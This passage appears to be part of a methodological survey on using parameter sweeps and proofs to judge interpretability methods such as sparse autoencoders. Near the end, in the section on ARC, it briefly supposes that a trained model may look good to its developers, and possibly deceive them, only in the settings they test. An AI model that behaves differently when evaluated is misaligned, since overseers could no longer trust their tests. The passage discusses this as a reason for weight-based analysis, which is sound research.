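Good scores on these properties did not guarantee control over the model. In a steering test late in pretraining, adding concept directions brought out the chosen concepts more strongly than prompting did (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2) but produced much worse text (0.97 against 1.59). Many less common concepts did not activate at any steering strength. The team concluded that the model needed to encounter steering during training and added a phase for this.

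The effect on the model's general abilities seems modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The team argues that this effect does not grow with scale. But the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling-8B, which puts the small models at a disadvantage and exaggerates the improvement with size.

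### Controlled sweeps and sweeps on existing models

Researchers who train the subject model themselves can change its sparsity and almost nothing else, which isn't possible when comparing existing families such as Pythia and Qwen2.5. But they still have to decide what to hold equal, because a sparse model usually has to be wider than a dense one to reach the same loss. Comparing it with both a dense model of the same width and one with the same loss, as Korznikov and colleagues did, is safer than using only one of these controls.

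The results of a controlled sweep apply most directly to models trained in the same way. More training text made circuits larger in OpenAI's weight-sparse models but improved concept alignment in Guide Labs' models. These findings are compatible because they concern different measures and different kinds of model, but neither predicts how more text would affect the interpretability of an ordinary transformer. Researchers cannot use Guide Labs' measures to test this, because the measures require a concept module, which ordinary transformers lack.

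Sweeps on existing models, such as the Pythia circuit study, describe models trained in the ordinary way but, unlike experiments on controlled models, cannot easily isolate a cause. Researchers can combine the two approaches by finding a mechanism in a controlled model and testing its consequences in an ordinary one. The OpenAI team did this when it predicted the mistake on long lists from a sparse circuit and then found it in dense models.

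## Designing a sweep and judging what it establishes

What a sweep can establish depends largely on decisions that researchers make before the first run.

### The claim and the settings

The first step in designing a sweep is to decide what result would count against the method. "SAEs work across model sizes" is too vague for any result to contradict. A testable version might be "On language models with up to 10 billion parameters, a trained SAE beats one with a frozen random decoder on one-latent probing by at least 0.02, at every L0 from 50 to 400." A gap of 0.01 at an L0 of 400 would refute this, unless the shortfall was just noise in the metric.

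Writing down the claim before seeing the results helps, because afterwards people can usually find a reason to exclude the bad ones. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), which tested a geometric prediction about SAEs on Gemma, fixed its hypotheses, decision rule, analysis and smallest effect of interest before anyone inspected the measurements. The result was the reverse of the prediction, and readers have less reason to suspect that someone adjusted the analysis to get it.

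The claim also determines which settings to include. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, ask researchers to describe the population they want to draw conclusions about and explain how their examples represent it. That population may differ from the model's ordinary inputs, since people often use interpretability for high-stakes or unusual cases. Sanchez and Yu also want methods tested on dozens of varied tasks, while most are tested on only a handful.

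A sweep should extend past the point where researchers expect the method to fail. If every run succeeds, they learn only that the failure point is somewhere outside the range tested.

Researchers running a sweep must choose whether to freeze the method or retune it at each setting. Freezing tests one configuration, such as an L0 of 100 for every model. Retuning tests whether the method can work when properly tuned, and is fair only if every setting gets the same tuning procedure and budget. If a frozen method fails at some settings, it may only need a different L0, so it is worth retuning there.

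### Varying settings together

Changing one setting at a time takes few runs, but it can miss interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on another. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the best L0 on the synthetic data with 50 features fell from 11 to about 7.6 when the SAE had only 25 latents. The quality scores below are invented to match that pattern.

| | L0 = 7.6 | L0 = 11 |
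|---|---|---|
| 25 latents | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50 latents | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Suppose a researcher starts with 25 latents and an L0 of 7.6. Raising L0 alone lowers the score by 0.10, and widening the dictionary alone lowers it by 0.05. The researcher would expect both changes together to give 0.65 and would probably never try them, although they give the best SAE in the table. The interaction is the difference between the effects of L0 at the two widths:

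(1.00 − 0.75) − (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.35

Peng and colleagues saw something similar when they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on text embeddings, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the dictionary grew. At the smallest width, a latent for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of inputs with the prefix "ab". This fell to 24% at 2,048 latents and was 95% at the largest width. The dip was probably caused by too few active latents at the middle widths, though it looked like an effect of width alone. It went away when the team gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones.

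The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of settings and values. Five settings with two values each give 32 combinations, and with three values each they give 243. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) studied five on-or-off design choices in small language models by training only 16 of the 32 combinations, with two seeds each. The 16 are balanced so that the effects of single choices and of pairs can be told apart. However, each estimate also includes an interaction among the remaining choices. For example, the estimated interaction between two choices includes the three-way interaction among the other three. More seeds would reduce the noise but could not separate these two interactions.

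### Seeds and held-out settings

Extra seeds and extra settings reduce different kinds of uncertainty. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, separates variation between training seeds from variation between the maps on which it tested its agents, and from noise in the evaluation. The same approach works for a sweep. If each of C settings has the same S seeds, and the researchers score each run R times, the variance of the overall average is

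σ²(seed)/S + σ²(setting)/C + σ²(seed × setting)/(SC) + σ²(scoring)/(SCR)

The second term does not contain S, so adding seeds does not reduce it. If scores vary between corpora with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average over three corpora estimates the average for corpora in general with a standard error of at least 0.05/√3 ≈ 0.03, even with a thousand seeds. A conclusion about corpora in general therefore requires more corpora, though extra seeds are useful for comparing two particular settings.

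Seeds are also easy to choose selectively. *Memory or a Clock?* avoided this by writing down the rule for generating its 30 seeds before any run started.

Researchers should hold out some settings and predict their results before running them. Holding out a whole model or corpus is a harder test than holding out random cells of the grid, because researchers can usually predict a random cell's result from its close neighbours.

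Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, used 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to study how quickly reconstruction improves with width at each layer. A flexible curve based only on a layer's depth fitted the observed layers well but predicted held-out blocks of adjacent layers badly. A model based on the shape of each layer's activations predicted them much better. It explained 83% and 96% of the variation in the two Gemma models, even when the team also removed the layers next to each block from the fitting data.

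### What 45 successes establish

Suppose researchers test the claim about random decoders with three model sizes, three corpora, five L0 values and three seeds. They need 3 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 135 runs, each with a trained SAE and a baseline, but these cover only 45 distinct settings. When they average the results across seeds, the trained SAE outperforms the baseline by at least 0.02 in all 45 settings.

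If the method fails in a fraction q of settings, the probability of seeing no failures in 45 independent draws is (1 − q)⁴⁵. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/45) ≈ 0.064

The results are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. One failure would raise this upper bound to about 10%. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 settings without a failure.

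Using 135 in the formula would give 2.2% but would count each setting three times. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a study of tool-using AI agents, similarly notes that its 295,936 follow-up episodes come from 1,156 configurations, some of which recur in several grids, and that the repeats do not add independent evidence.

Even 45 is probably too high a count of independent settings. The formula assumes that the researchers drew the settings independently from the population they care about. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) makes this explicit by treating an experiment as a random draw of conditions from a probability distribution, which the experimenter has to choose. The settings in a grid are not drawn this way. The 45 settings in the example each use one of the same three models, so if failure depends mainly on the model, there are effectively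 three draws. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, and that still assumes someone chose the three models at random.

To justify the 6% figure, the researchers would have to list the models, corpora and L0 values that people use and draw 45 combinations from that list at random. This would give a more accurate failure rate, but a grid makes it easier to see the effect of each setting. A reasonable compromise is to use a grid to look for causes, then a smaller random sample to estimate how often the method fails.

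### From small models to a frontier model

A random sample of small models would still contain no frontier models, so the bound would not apply to them. Frontier models differ from a typical test model in training data, architecture and post-training as well as size. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that much of the detailed work in mechanistic interpretability has been done on small and mid-sized models and narrow tasks, and that whether automated circuit discovery is reliable on frontier models is still an open question.

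Any conclusion about frontier models therefore needs a reason to think that the differences don't matter. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) argues that findings on a small model should carry over to larger models in the same family, because models' internal representations become more alike as they grow and capabilities improve smoothly with size.

The first reason has some support. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used a linear map, fitted on unlabelled prompts, to transfer a refusal direction and two probe-like tools between 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. How well the transferred tools worked depended on the prompts used to fit the map. This is evidence that particular directions can transfer when someone fits a map for them, but not that a whole method transfers with its settings.

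Smooth progress in capabilities is a weaker reason, because an interpretability method's behavior can change abruptly while the usual curves stay smooth. In the analysis of feature manifolds by Michaud and colleagues, for example, the loss curve stays smooth even when most new latents capture no new features. Researchers also disagree on the direction of some effects. The paper on analog models predicts that larger models have less superposition, while the survey reports the hypothesis that they have more.

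Extrapolating a fitted curve is risky for another reason. Suppose researchers measure an error of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 on models with 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters. All three of these curves fit reasonably well (x is the size in billions):

| Curve | Error at 1, 4 and 16 billion | Prediction at 1,024 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 + 0.20 × x^(−0.5) | 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.30 × x^(−0.25) | 0.30, 0.21, 0.15 | 0.05 |
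| 0.30 − 0.125u + 0.025u², with u = log₄x | 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.30 |

The exact fit of the first and third curves is no evidence for either, because each has three adjustable constants and only three points to fit, as with the steering curve for three Llama 2 models. The second curve has only two constants, but it misses the middle point by 0.01, which noise could easily explain. A fourth size would help, particularly if it is much larger than the others and the researchers predict its result in advance. Madsen and colleagues did this with their 8-billion-parameter model. The results confirmed some of their scaling laws but showed that their prediction for independence loss was poor.

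Zaher and colleagues had SAEs of only two common widths for most layers of the Gemma models, too few to tell whether the error was approaching a lower limit. They estimated that limit only at the six layers with at least three usable widths, and described the resulting pattern as suggestive.

### Uses and limits of a sweep

Sweeps are most useful for refuting general claims, since one real exception is enough. But if each of 45 settings has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 90% chance of at least one. Researchers who find a single failure should therefore rerun that setting with new seeds before rejecting the claim.

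A sweep can also show where a method stops working, as with the sharp rise in decoder similarity at low L0. It can rank settings on a given metric within the range tested.

Sweeps can also suggest mechanisms, though this is harder when the possible causes are correlated. In Gemma 2 9B, Zaher and colleagues found that curvature, which measures how much the surface formed by the activations bends, best predicted how slowly an SAE improved with width. It explained 93% of the variation between layers. Intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the activations vary locally, explained 81%, but layers with high curvature also tended to have high intrinsic dimension.

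The team then created 150 artificial surfaces on which it varied dimension and curvature independently. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82% of the variation in the rate of improvement and curvature only 9%. Curvature mattered more for the error that remained at the largest width. Curvature had probably looked so important in Gemma because a high remaining error flattens the error curve and makes improvement seem slower. If the team had studied only Gemma, curvature would have wrongly seemed to be the main cause of slow improvement.

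A sweep on an ordinary language model cannot show that a method found the right features, because the model's true features are unknown and every SAE in the sweep could merge the same pairs of them.

A sweep also cannot rule out effects of variables that nobody varied, or guarantee that good results will hold outside the tested range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only a few layers because training SAEs at every layer was too expensive, and wrote that they had no reason to expect meaningfully different behaviour in the others. They may be right about L0, but Zaher and colleagues have since shown that the effect of width varies a great deal between layers.

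### An algorithm with a recovery proof

These limits are a reason to want proofs. Sharkey and colleagues list the lack of solid theoretical foundations for methods like SAEs as an open problem. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a training algorithm that provably recovers every feature under stated conditions.

The algorithm controls how often each latent fires by adjusting its bias, the encoder's offset for that latent. Ordinary training updates the SAE's other weights, while a separate rule lowers a latent's bias if it fires more often than its target frequency and raises the bias if it almost never fires. Since nobody knows how common a model's features are, the full version, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), divides the latents into groups with target frequencies ranging from very high to very low.

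The theorem covers a simplified version with one target frequency p. It assumes that feature directions are random Gaussian vectors and, in its simplest form, that each activation is a sum of exactly s features, chosen at random and equally strong. If a feature occurs with frequency f and the activations have d dimensions, recovery requires approximately

f ≤ p ≤ the smaller of √f and d × f

A latent can therefore fire more often than its feature occurs and still learn it. For a feature that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the target firing rate can be as high as one in 100 if there are enough dimensions. The range of workable targets narrows once the number of features exceeds the square of the number of dimensions. Chen and colleagues expect language models to be in this harder regime. But Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, would need more than 5.3 million features to be in it, and nobody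 knows how many it has.

The theorem also requires a very wide SAE, with about n × p^(−s) latents for n features. With s = 3, even the most favourable p allowed gives roughly n³ latents, or 2 million for 128 features, whereas 512 were enough in the experiments. The requirement is therefore far from tight, and it would be impossible to meet at the sparsity of a real language model. With a million features, 100 of them active at a time, the required number of latents would have more than 300 digits.

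Chen and colleagues also tested GBA on synthetic data that break the assumption of a fixed number of active features. The data had 128 features in 42 dimensions, with three features active in half the inputs and 20 in the other half. The table shows the share of features recovered with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

| SAE | Features recovered |
|---|---|
| TopK, k = 20 | 98.4% |
| TopK, k = 30 | 24.2% |
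| TopK, k = 50 | 23.4% |
| GBA, wide range of target frequencies | 100% |
| GBA, badly chosen target frequencies | 3.9% |

GBA has the advantage of not requiring the right k, but its target frequencies must cover those of the features. A wide range of frequencies is easier to choose than a single correct L0.

Results on language models were mixed. On Gemma 2 2B, GBA was best on four of nine measures, including explained variance and absorption, but narrowly had the lowest sparse-probing score of seven SAEs. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the team compared six runs with different seeds, each with about 66,000 latents. On average, 0.37% of the latents in one GBA run had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 0.32% for TopK.

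This result suggests that the theorem does not describe the Qwen SAEs. If it did, every run would contain a nearly exact copy of every feature, so any two runs would share at least as many latents as the model has features. But the shared 0.37% of 66,000 latents is about 240, and a language model surely has more than 240 features. Either the model's activations violate the theorem's assumptions or the SAEs were too narrow. Either way, the proof guarantees nothing about the latents that GBA found.

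### Testable theories of features

Peng and colleagues instead start with an account of what a feature is, the linear representation hypothesis, and derive what SAEs should find. They assume that a dictionary of features describes every activation exactly, using at most K features at a time, and that the data contain a rich enough variety of feature combinations. They then prove that no smaller dictionary can describe the same activations unless it sometimes uses at least 2K features at once. In this sense, the original features are the natural units. The proof checker Lean has verified their theoretical results.

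The earlier prediction that wider SAEs add rarer features comes from a second theorem. It guarantees that an SAE will recover a feature whose frequency exceeds, by a constant factor, the combined frequency of all the features the SAE has no room for. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−1.5), the number of features it covers grows only as the cube root of the dictionary width. Ignoring the constant, an SAE with 131,072 latents is guaranteed to recover only about 50 features. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

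The theory's value lies more in its predictions, which could have been wrong. It predicts that SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of such SAEs, whereas the median for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation, was 1%. The theory also predicts that a large enough SAE should represent both a general concept and its special cases. On three hierarchies, including places and species, recovery at every level was best at the two largest widths. These tests used two text-embedding models, so the predictions still need testing on the internal activations of models that generate text.

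*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) considers whether latents keep splitting as SAEs get wider. For an SAE with a sparsity penalty, one optimal solution at very large widths gives every data point its own latent. The number of latents an optimal SAE needs depends on the strength of the penalty and on how many data points lie in the same direction from the SAE's bias. When the data formed a simple cross, an SAE with 30 available latents needed only four, one for each arm. Splitting could therefore stop at a small width or continue to a very large one, depending on the data and the penalty, which is another reason to vary width and sparsity together.

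### Rejecting a method on paper

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies much less on experiments. Its researchers are dissatisfied with an algorithm if they can think of any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down, so they can rule out most algorithms without implementing them. This lets them consider many ideas quickly, though they acknowledge that it may miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models.

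Standard SAE training fails this test because it cannot separate two features that always occur together. We can think of this counterexample in a few minutes, while a sweep might never reveal the problem. But we can't tell from the counterexample how often this happens in a language model, and a method that fails on a few unusual pairs could still be useful.

A more recent account on ARC's site, written from one researcher's point of view, describes a stricter principle, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. In its example, every whole number up to 2³⁰ has a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen numbers have a value of +1 and 40 have −1, ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 0.2. Following the stricter principle means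 starting from an estimate of zero, treating the values as unrelated, and counting only the 100 numbers checked, which gives 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

By this standard, 45 successful settings provide almost no evidence about the 46th, because training has heavily optimised the model to look good to its developers, and possibly to deceive them. If so, the settings people test may be exactly the ones where nothing goes wrong. ARC therefore wants to estimate a model's behaviour from its weights instead of from samples of its output.

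ARC has made progress on this for simple networks. One of its best algorithms estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, on Gaussian inputs more efficiently than sampling does. However, its accuracy is averaged over random weights, and trained weights are not random. According to the account, ARC has no non-trivial example of learned structure that it fully understands, and the inputs people send to a chatbot can only be studied empirically.

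### Combining theory and sweeps

Empirical researchers can reply that a proof is only as useful as its assumptions, and that someone has to test these on real models. Such assumptions include GBA's random directions, the identifiability condition in the four-condition theorem, and the exact sparsity in Peng and colleagues' theory. Applying ARC's rule also takes some knowledge of real networks, since researchers have to decide which failure stories are plausible. This reply seems right to me, but sweeps are still not sufficient, because without a theory researchers have little basis for choosing which of countless possible settings to test.

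Theory and sweeps work best together when the theory predicts where a method will fail and the sweep covers both sides of that boundary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this for L0 by pairing a proof about values that are too low with tests on synthetic data. Chen and colleagues predicted that the range of workable target frequencies would narrow when the number of features exceeds d², and observed this in synthetic tests on both sides of that threshold.

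Armstrong and colleagues applied this approach to real models. They proved that a linear map can transfer a tool between two models if the models correspond linearly on the data used to fit the map. From this result they derived a coverage score that needs no labels. In more than 16,000 runs, the score tracked how well tools transferred. It is more helpful than an average success rate over pairs already tested, because a user can calculate it for a new pair of models before relying on the transferred tool.

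GBA would be a good method to test in the same way. SynthSAEBench has correlated features, hierarchies and unequal frequencies, all of which differ from the simple data the theorem assumes. Researchers could introduce these one at a time and then together, and record where recovery starts to fail. They could then estimate from a language model's activations which side of that boundary the model is likely to be on.
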